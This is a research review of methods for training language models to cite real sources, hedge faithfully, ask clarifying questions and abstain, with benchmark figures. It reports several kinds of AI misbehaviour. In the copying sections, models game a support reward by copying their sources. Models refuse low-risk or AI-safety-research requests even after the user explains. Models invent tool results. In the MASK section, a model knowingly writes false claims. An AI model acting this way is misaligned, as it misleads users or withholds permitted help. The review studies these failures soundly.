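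This method guarantees a real reference for any work in the database, which no training method described here can do. But about one reference in six was to the wrong paper. Szeider attributes these errors to ambiguous requests and suggests that the model ask the user which paper they mean. The software also doesn't check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it, so the model still has to choose one that does.

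### Training a model to find the right paper

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make that choice. They took passages from published papers, hid the citation in each, and had the model find the cited paper. The model could take up to five actions, such as searching the Semantic Scholar index or inspecting a result, and had to select a paper its searches had returned. Like Szeider's system, it could therefore cite only works in the index.

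The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO on 350 passages, with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned 1 point if the model selected the paper the original author had cited and 0 otherwise. They then tested the model on 299 passages from 2025 papers. None of the missing papers appeared in the 2024 collection that supplied the training passages.

| System | Right paper selected | Right paper among search results | Selected when found |
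|---|---|---|---|
| Top result of one fixed query | 35.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 49.4% | 58.6% | 84.2% |
| AttriCite | 59.8% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% | 70.9% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | – | – |

The trained model selected the right paper about 10 percentage points more often than it did before training. Most of this gain came from better searching. With the trained model's search results and the untrained model's rate of selecting correctly, accuracy would have been 57.4%, which accounts for 8 of the 10 points. Training only on computer science passages also raised accuracy on 143 biomedical passages, from 42.9% to 54.1%.

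Searching was still the main weakness, since the right paper never appeared in about a third of attempts. The real failure rate may be higher, because the researchers kept only passages whose missing paper turned up in a search for words from the passage. They also didn't compare GRPO with fine-tuning on successful searches, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning was necessary.

The reward counts only the paper the author cited as correct. The model gets no reward for finding a different paper, even if it supports the passage equally well, and would get full reward for finding one the author cited by mistake. As with any binary reward, the model also has no incentive to admit that its search failed. Choi and colleagues describe checking whether the paper supports the claim as a separate step that should come afterward.

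### Measuring support

The usual measures of support are citation recall and citation precision. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), an early attempt to train models to cite, defines recall as the percentage of sentences that the cited passages support, and precision as the percentage of citations that help support their sentence.

ALCE, the benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues built, makes both definitions exact enough for a program to apply. A sentence counts towards recall if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, taken together, support all of it. A citation counts towards precision if its sentence passes that test and the cited passage either supports the sentence by itself or is needed because the other cited passages don't support the sentence without it. A separate language model judges support.

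Here is an invented answer about a bridge:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Does the sentence pass? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932. | A, which gives the date | Yes | A |
| It took eight years and cost £6 million. | B, which gives the time, and C, which gives the cost | Yes | B and C |
| It has eight traffic lanes. | D, which says so, and A, which doesn't | Yes | D |
| It is the country's most photographed bridge. | E, which only calls it popular | No | none |

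Three of the four sentences pass, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. B and C both count because the second sentence needs both.

These measures have known flaws. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that not every statement needs a citation and that precision can be too harsh on answers with many citations. Neither measure tests whether the source is right, so a false claim passes if the cited passage contains the same error.

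Citation quality also depends on when the model sees the sources. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 73.6% when it read the passages before writing. When it wrote from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passages, recall was only 26.7%, although the answers were nearly as accurate. Writing a sentence from a source is apparently much easier than finding a source for a finished sentence.

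A system can apply the support test without training the model that writes the answer. In *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), one model drafts an answer with citations, and a second model removes statements that their cited passages don't support. The first model also writes a separate answer from each useful passage, and the second model checks those statements in the same way. The first model then combines everything that passed into a final answer. This improved citation quality without making the answers less accurate, but the system must run all these steps for every question.

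### DR Tulu: rewarding supported claims

Training can instead make the support test part of the reward. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research a question online and write a long report. The model tags each sourced claim with the identifier of a snippet, a short piece of text that one of its searches returned.

The citation reward has two parts. One is the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the model actually retrieved. For the other, a language model extracts the claims from the report, and a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each claim two scores. The score for support is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The score for relevance is 1 or 0. A claim without a citation gets full marks if it needs none, but if it needs one, its support score is 0. The two scores combine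 into an F1 score, 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance), and the full reward is:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of identifiers that match

For example, a report might make four claims:

| Claim | Citation | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieved snippet that fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Retrieved snippet that partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
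| 3 | Invented identifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | None, although it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average F1 is 0.42, and two of the three identifiers match, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.52. The reward gives a lower score for invented sources than for real ones that don't support the claims. It would be 0 if every identifier were invented, but 0.4 if every claim had a real citation that failed to support it.

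The researchers fine-tuned DR Tulu on examples from stronger systems, mainly GPT-5, and then applied reinforcement learning. On a set of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 77.4% for precision and 43.1% for recall on the same questions, but the comparison is imperfect because it cites whole web pages and DR Tulu cites short snippets. A system that runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed procedure scored higher than both, with 92.4% precision and 81.2% recall.

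The citation reward's contribution to the improvement is less clear. Most of the training signal came from rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question and updates during training. The researchers split one run at step 650 and continued it with and without the citation reward. By step 1,300, the two versions scored nearly the same on the literature questions (86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it), even though citation precision and recall make up half of that score.

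In the main run, they turned the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped helping and was slowing training. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality was falling. The model seems to have kept the skill for a while without the reward, but not indefinitely.

### Raising the score by copying

A model can also raise its citation score by copying its sources word for word. Gao, Yen and colleagues noticed in 2023 that an answer that just repeats the top search result and cites it gets an almost perfect citation score. Shao and colleagues give this kind of copying as an example of what their changing rubrics can penalize.

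Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied what happens when a model trains on such a score. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model judged to be supported by the supplied passages. It ignored citation tags, but it relied on the same kind of judgement as DR Tulu's citation reward.

Copied sentences almost always pass this check. In one dataset with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The reward depends on how often each kind passes and on the share of sentences that are copied:

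reward = pass rate of own sentences + share copied × (pass rate of copied sentences − pass rate of own sentences)

With those figures, a model that copied nothing would score 87.8%, and one that copied half of its sentences would score 93.0%, even though the sentences it wrote itself would be no more reliable.

Ordinary GRPO training on a set of ambiguous factual questions raised Qwen3.5-9B's reward from 87.1% to 98.9%. The share of copied text in its answers rose from 39% to 73%, the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected facts they contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

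The usual remedies for copying caused other problems. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the amount of copying at its earlier level, but the model declined more questions and wrote more empty sentences, such as "The song was released" when asked about a song. A direct penalty for copying made the model decline most questions.

### Crediting only the model's own sentences

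Pham and colleagues propose a reward called Authored-Sentence Credit, or ASC. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of its words are in stretches of five or more words copied from the passages.
- The checker doesn't accept it on the basis of the question alone, which rules out empty sentences.
- The checker gives a probability above 50% that the passages support it.

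The credit rises with the checker's probability p:

credit = 1 − ln p ÷ ln 0.5

This value is 0 at 50%, about 0.58 at 75% and 1 at 100%, so the model gains by writing sentences that the sources clearly support.

ASC also changes how GRPO uses the reward. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence in a good answer becomes more likely. ASC gives each sentence its own advantage by comparing it with all the sentences in the eight answers sampled for that question. In one example, an answer had a copied sentence, an empty one and a well-supported one in the model's own words. GRPO gave all three an advantage of +0.5, while ASC gave +1 to the well-supported sentence and −1 to the other two.

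The researchers trained four models and tested each on five datasets. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Training | Own sentences without support | Supported own sentences per answer | Copied text | Empty sentences | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 28% | 5% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 82% | 80% |
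| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 13% | 0.2% |

The copying penalty left the fewest unsupported sentences, but mostly because the model no longer wrote anything that needed support. ASC reduced errors while the model wrote more. Across all twenty combinations of model and dataset, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by a median of 46%. Human annotators also found an improvement when they compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 250 questions, though they still judged 24.8% of sentences unsupported after ASC training, down from 33.2%.

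The copying test matches only exact words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. Pham and colleagues also accept that the simpler reward suits cases where users want direct quotations.

ASC's low rate of declining to answer isn't always an advantage. The reward gives credit for supported sentences and none for declining, so the trained models declined less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, a language model acting as judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a second objective that rewards a model for declining when its sources don't contain the answer.

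## What should a model offer when it cannot answer reliably?

A bare "I don't know" avoids a false claim, but it also withholds anything useful the model could have offered. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child and leaves out the child's weight, which determines the dose. The model has several options besides guessing and refusing:

| Option | Invented response | What it relies on |
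|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "Give her 250 mg." | A guess at her weight |
| Less specific claim | "Her dose depends on her weight, so don't use the adult dose." | The vaguer claim being true and still useful |
| Partial answer, gap marked | "Leave several hours between doses. I can't give the amount without her weight." | Knowing which part is doubtful |
| Clarifying question | "How much does she weigh, and what strength is the medicine?" | The parent knowing the answer |
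| Pointer to a source | "The leaflet should list doses by weight, and a pharmacist can confirm." | The source being available |
| Safer alternative, if the parent wants to exceed the limit | "Don't give more than the leaflet allows. If she's still in pain, call a pharmacist or doctor." | Recognizing the danger |
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | Nothing |

The best option depends on what is missing. Suppose a parent asks what dose of a medicine to give a child. If the model can only partly recall the dosing rule, it can mark the rule as doubtful. If it can recall the rule but hasn't been given the child's weight, it should ask for the weight, because even "probably 250 mg" would be a guess. If the parent mentions a photo of the label that never arrived, the model should say that it didn't receive the photo. One response can also combine several of these options.

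### Matching words to the model's own uncertainty

A model that marks part of an answer as doubtful has to choose between phrases like "probably" and "I'm fairly sure". In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call such wording faithfully calibrated if it matches the model's intrinsic confidence. They estimate this confidence by sampling several responses and measuring how consistently the responses support the same statement.

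A model's stated confidence is faithful if it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer, and calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model gives the same wrong dosing rule in all of 20 responses. Calling the rule "certainly" right would be faithful, because the answer never varies, but it would mislead a parent who relied on it. A calibrated model can also be unfaithful, for example if it states 60% confidence in every answer even though its repeated answers nearly always agree on some questions and rarely agree on others.

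Faithful calibration addresses Yu and colleagues' complaint that RLCR's confidence scores didn't track agreement among sampled answers, but it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

### How RLMF ranks responses

Liu and colleagues call their training method reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), where metacognition means judging one's own performance. They hypothesize that a model able to predict how well it does a task is better placed to improve at it.

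The model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and GRPO compares 32 responses to the same question. The reward covers faithfulness, correctness, factual calibration and format. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are, as a number from 0 to 1. Training compares that prediction with the actual share of faithful scores, F:

F = sentences whose score is within 0.10 of intrinsic confidence ÷ all sentences

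Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

Z is 1 when the prediction is perfect. If a response's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. It doesn't change the other parts of the advantage or adjust below-average responses.

For example, suppose three of a response's four sentences have faithful scores, so F is 0.75, and the faithfulness part of its advantage is +0.20. If the model predicted 0.75, Z is 1 and the advantage doubles to +0.40. If it predicted 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the advantage is +0.35. Training therefore favours whichever of two equally faithful responses the model judged more accurately. Since the multiplier is never below 1, a poor self-assessment can't push a faithful response below an unfaithful one on this part of the advantage.

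In this example, even a badly wrong prediction raises the advantage by 75%, so RLMF gives more weight to faithfulness in general as well as to accurate self-assessment. Comparing RLMF with standard reinforcement learning therefore can't separate the effects of these two changes.

The model's self-assessments also determine which questions it trains on. Before training, it answers a pool of questions, hedges where it is unsure, and gives each answer a score from 0 to 100 for how well the wording matches its confidence. Half of the questions chosen for training have the highest scores and half have the lowest.

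### What RLMF achieved

Liu and colleagues trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested them on ten datasets. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score here compares intrinsic confidence with accuracy, so lower is better. These are the averages for the two largest models and two commercial ones:

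| Model | Method | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | RLMF, confidence scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
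| | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF, confidence scores | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| | RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Special prompt | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | Special prompt | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |

Both small models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully than the commercial ones, although they had much less knowledge. The paper's headline gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning comes from Qwen. The gain for Llama was 9%, but its Brier score was worse than with standard training, so its intrinsic confidence was a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

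RLMF helped Qwen most on unfamiliar questions. Qwen scored 0.75 with standard training and 0.85 with RLMF on PopQA, compared with 0.20 and 0.82 on HaluEval, a hallucination test. The models trained on only one dataset during reinforcement learning, a point Liu and colleagues emphasize, but an earlier fine-tuning stage used examples with confidence scores from all ten evaluation tasks.

The choice of training questions also had a large effect on accuracy. Training Qwen on randomly chosen questions reduced its accuracy to 23%, though its faithfulness score was still 0.76.

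### Turning scores into ordinary wording

A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, edits the original response to express the scores in words. It receives a choice of hedges suited to each sentence's score, along with instructions about style and audience, and makes the edited response read naturally. A sentence with a middling score might begin "It's likely that", while one with a high score might need no hedge.

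Liu and colleagues kept this step out of the reinforcement learning because such training tends to make a model repeat a few stock phrases, and the usual measures of faithfulness don't penalize repetition. Keeping the step separate also lets a developer change the style for doctors or parents without retraining the model.

Human annotators compared the rewritten responses with those of the model fine-tuned on hedged answers. They preferred the rewritten ones 98% of the time for naturalness and 95% for helpfulness. The annotators judged the quality of the wording, so these results don't show whether readers made better decisions.

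### Does expressed doubt help readers?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested readers' decisions directly in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's responses expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The improvement seems to have come from people relying less on wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

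Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence also helps. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's default explanations. They overestimated it less when the explanations were reworded to reflect the model's internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

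Hedging is useful only to the extent that it separates doubtful answers from reliable ones. For numerical confidence, AUROC measures this separation. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. If it hedges all 100, a reader has to check every one to find the errors. If it hedges only 40, and these include 25 of the errors, the reader can check those 40 and catch 25 of the 30 errors.

Leaving out hedges altogether is also risky, because readers in *Relying on the Unreliable* trusted plain answers about as much as ones that expressed certainty. Even a well-placed hedge may not be enough for someone who has to act. The parent still doesn't know what dose to give after reading "probably 250 mg", but can weigh the child or read the leaflet.

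### Rewarding useful questions

A clarifying question is worth asking if it improves the answer enough to justify the user's time and effort. Asking for a child's weight is clearly worthwhile if knowing it raises the chance of a correct dose from 30% to 95%. Asking for the child's name would add effort without improving the answer.

Without training, models can be poor at telling these cases apart. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a model on dialogues in which it had to work out which object a user meant. By default, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the dialogues that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Few of its questions were about which object the user meant, and most offered other help, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Its accuracy was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.2% it reached when it never asked anything.

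Training can largely teach models when to ask clarifying questions. One trained model asked in every ambiguous dialogue and in no others. Learning when to stop was harder. In dialogues that needed three questions, the model asked the right number 66.7% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 34.2% after training with ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method. BACE was the only reinforcement learning method that matched supervised fine-tuning on overall reward.

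*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) separates the decision to ask a clarifying question from the quality of the question. Its method, CIGAsk, gives one reward for asking when a request is ambiguous and another for how much the exchange helped, which it estimates using a frozen reference model and the known correct answer. With only the reward for helpfulness, the model asked good questions but too few of them, while the reward for asking, used alone, led it to recognize more of the ambiguous requests but ask less productive questions.

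*SpeakRL* (2025) similarly distinguishes when to ask from what to ask. It uses 25,000 synthetic conversations, and a language model judges the quality of each question.

A good question must also be one the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about software tasks with missing details, and rewarded it for asking relevant, answerable questions. CLARITI helped solve 36.8% of the tasks, about the same as GPT-5, but asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Asking more questions often failed to improve performance or even lowered it, because some answers added irrelevant information.

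These results come largely from simulated users, who may be more patient and better informed than real ones. In CIGAsk's main experiments, GPT-4o played a cooperative user who knew exactly what the request meant. A real parent might not know the child's weight, or might give it in pounds when the model assumes kilograms. CIGAsk also learns from annotators' judgements of which requests are ambiguous, so it may work less well for people who phrase requests differently.

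### Admitting that a tool or attachment is missing

Sometimes a model can't answer because it lacks a file or a tool rather than a fact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of such cases, with two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but no suitable tool is connected. In the other, the prompt has an unfilled template field, names an attachment that isn't there, or refers to an earlier conversation that never happened. The model passes if it acknowledges the gap instead of inventing a result.

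Mythos Preview invented results less often than earlier Claude models in both sets. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card, gives the rates from its charts:

| Model | No invention, tool missing | No invention, context missing |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier Claude model on each set | 61.8% (Haiku 4.5) | 80.8% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 26.0% of the missing-tool prompts, but this exaggerates its weakness, because Anthropic chose prompts on which the model tended to hallucinate.

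When a prompt called for a tool they didn't have, earlier models often wrote a fake tool call and a fake result, as if a program had run. Mythos Preview typically said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. But it still failed on about 15% of these prompts, where a user might mistake an invented result for a real one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in automated audits, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task.

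### Safe completions: a useful response to a risky request

A model may also withhold an accurate answer because it could help someone cause harm. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI calls such requests dual-use.

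Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse, which makes its behaviour sensitive to wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used two differently worded prompts to ask OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. The model gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious.

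Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the response instead. Fine-tuning first teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

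The helpfulness score can be high either because the response does what the user asked or because it supports the user's underlying goals in another way. Invented scores for four responses to a dual-use request show the effect:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General answer with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
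| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Helpfulness cannot make up for a safety score of zero, but a bare refusal scores poorly too. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour, which now judges responses by whether they would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

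Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious requests overall, though responses to malicious requests about illicit behaviour were slightly less safe. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and concrete alternatives a 3, so it rewards the behaviour the training was designed to produce.

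Human reviewers provide a more independent check. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| | Safe completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

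The remaining failures were also milder. In the matched comparison, the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completion training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two released models differ in many other ways, so the matched comparison is better evidence of the training method's effect.

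These experiments measured danger and usefulness, not uncertainty about facts. A similar reward could apply when a model cannot answer reliably, but a grader would need to check whether the partial answer is true.

OpenAI still uses safe completions, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies them to the actions of AI agents as well as to text. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer excessive or judgemental caveats. Astra still has a refusal boundary, which OpenAI trained it to let the company tighten for users it flags as high risk. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also keeps the refusal boundary, but adjusts a model's internal activations so that its refusals explain more and suggest constructive alternatives.

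Some models still refuse requests unnecessarily. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos Preview sometimes refused low-risk requests, such as writing marketing copy for a legitimate financial product, and usually kept refusing after the user explained the context. It also refused 18% of requests for help with AI safety research, up from 12% for Claude Opus 4.6, though most of those refusals were partial, and it offered to do the parts it considered safe.

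## How often do today's leading models answer wrongly instead of admitting doubt?

The best released models now answer most hard factual questions correctly. But when they don't know the answer, some still give a wrong one more often than they abstain. The broadest evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall.

### What AA-Omniscience asks

Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a group that combines science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from memory, without searching the web.

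Memorized knowledge matters even for models that can search, because they need it to choose what to search for. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that hasn't learned the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. They also argue that guessing does more harm in factual answers than in programming, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful.

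The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate excludes right answers from its denominator.

Anyone can download 600 of the original questions, so developers could train on them. Artificial Analysis checked for this when it launched version 1.1 in October 2026. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is little sign that models in general had memorized the public answers.

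### The leading model

Claude Fable 5.2 takes the top three places on version 1.1, at three settings for how much it reasons before answering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models in its title are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. Artificial Analysis gives the accuracy and net score for each setting, and the other columns follow from those two numbers:

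| Fable 5.2 setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Xhigh | 78% | 13% | 9% | 65 | 59% |
| High | 77% | 13% | 10% | 64 | 57% |

The published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the true hallucination rate at the max setting could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Extra reasoning raised accuracy slightly but made no clear difference to the hallucination rate.

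Leaving aside partly right answers, Fable 5.2 was right on about 87% of the questions it tried to answer (79 out of 91). That is well above the 50% threshold, but not high enough for uses where errors do serious harm. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the same responses would score 43. With a penalty of 9, they would score −29, and the model would do better by abstaining on every question. It might abstain more if the prompt stated such a high penalty, although the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested this way didn't adjust enough.

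A less capable Claude model may also have written some of these answers. When Fable's safeguards block a question, for example about biology, they can pass it to that model, and Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with this fallback on.

### A low rate can hide a lack of knowledge

On version 1.1 of Jackson and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had a rate of 1% on the earlier version, in the standings from after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026.

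A model can get a rate this low while answering almost nothing correctly. If it gets three questions out of 100 right and one wrong, and abstains on the other 96, its hallucination rate is 1 in 97, or about 1%, and its net score is 2. A model that gets 60 right and 2 wrong and abstains on 38 has a higher hallucination rate, 5%, but its net score is 58. The collapse that Che and colleagues describe, in which a model starts abstaining on nearly every question, would also produce a very low hallucination rate.

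Fable 5.2 holds the top three places, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score must be 64 or lower. Given that limit and its 4% hallucination rate, Carbon answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and it abstained or gave a partly right answer on at least a third.

Whether Carbon or Fable is the better choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable scores higher when a wrong answer loses 1 point. When a wrong answer loses 3 points, Carbon scores higher if it gets more than about 49% of the questions right. When a wrong answer loses 9 points, Carbon needs to get only about 5% right to beat Fable, but about 26% to score above zero.

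### What changed after November 2025

Only three models scored above zero in the first round of testing: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, in that order. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which Jackson and colleagues' announcement gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another. Soon afterwards, Gemini 3 Pro took first place with a score of 13, compared with 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes that lead mainly to the model's accuracy, which was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's. By then, four of the 40 models tested had positive scores.

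The highest score on the original version of Jackson and colleagues' test kept rising. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 around April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 44 in September.

Version 1.1 left out saturated questions, which models had come to answer so reliably that the results no longer distinguished between them. This lowered most models' scores. Suppose a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its net score is 50. If the new version removes 20 of the questions the model got right, 50 of the remaining 80 answers are right and 20 are wrong, so its net score falls to 37.5 although the model hasn't changed. Its hallucination rate stays at 67%, because the calculation ignores right answers.

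An easier test is therefore unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's score of 67. But the difference between that score and Fable 5.1's 43 on the original version doesn't measure how much the model improved. Hallucination rates are somewhat easier to compare across the two versions, at least for strong models, which would have answered nearly all the removed questions correctly.

This table shows four models with high accuracy for their time. The wrong answers and the column after them again come from calculation:

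| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

Wrong answers fell from about half of all questions to about an eighth, but the share of questions on which the models abstained or were partly right didn't grow. The newer models mostly answered correctly where the older ones had been wrong. Four models from two developers are too few to establish a general trend, and the last row uses a different set of questions, but there is no sign in these figures that the most accurate models abstained more often.

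GPT-6 Astra's net score was almost equal to Fable 5.1's, but it gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. Its accuracy was not among the three highest on the original version, so it was at most 65%. With a net score of 44, it must have answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. It therefore abstained or was partly right on at least 14%. Either Astra was able to answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, or it abstained more readily.

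### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic runs the public AA-Omniscience questions on its own models. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. That is 14 points higher than Artificial Analysis' score for Fable 5.1, even though the two models have identical weights.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error would be about 7 points if Anthropic used all 600 public questions. The choice of public questions probably doesn't explain it either, because public and private scores agree closely on version 1.1. Some of the gap may come from the fallback to weaker models, which affects Fable but not Mythos. The instructions and the grading may also have differed. Anthropic sorts responses into three categories, with none for partly right answers. Scores from different testers are therefore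 a poor basis for comparing models, even when the test has the same name.

Comparisons within Anthropic's own results are more reliable. Mythos 5.1 scored above every other Claude model except its predecessor, Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher, though the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Those changes roughly cancel out when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, but Mythos 5 would be the better model if the penalty were larger.

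The card also reports results from the MASK test, which establishes what a model believes, then checks whether it contradicts that belief when a user or the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) pushes it to. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 stayed honest less often than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. This result has little to do with missing knowledge.

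Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts that called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Mythos 5.1 identified the claims as false in its reasoning but wrote them anyway, partly because it judged the request "low-harm". Rewarding abstention would not obviously prevent this, because those rewards apply when a model lacks the answer. A reader who can't see the system prompt or the reasoning couldn't tell such a falsehood from an honest mistake.

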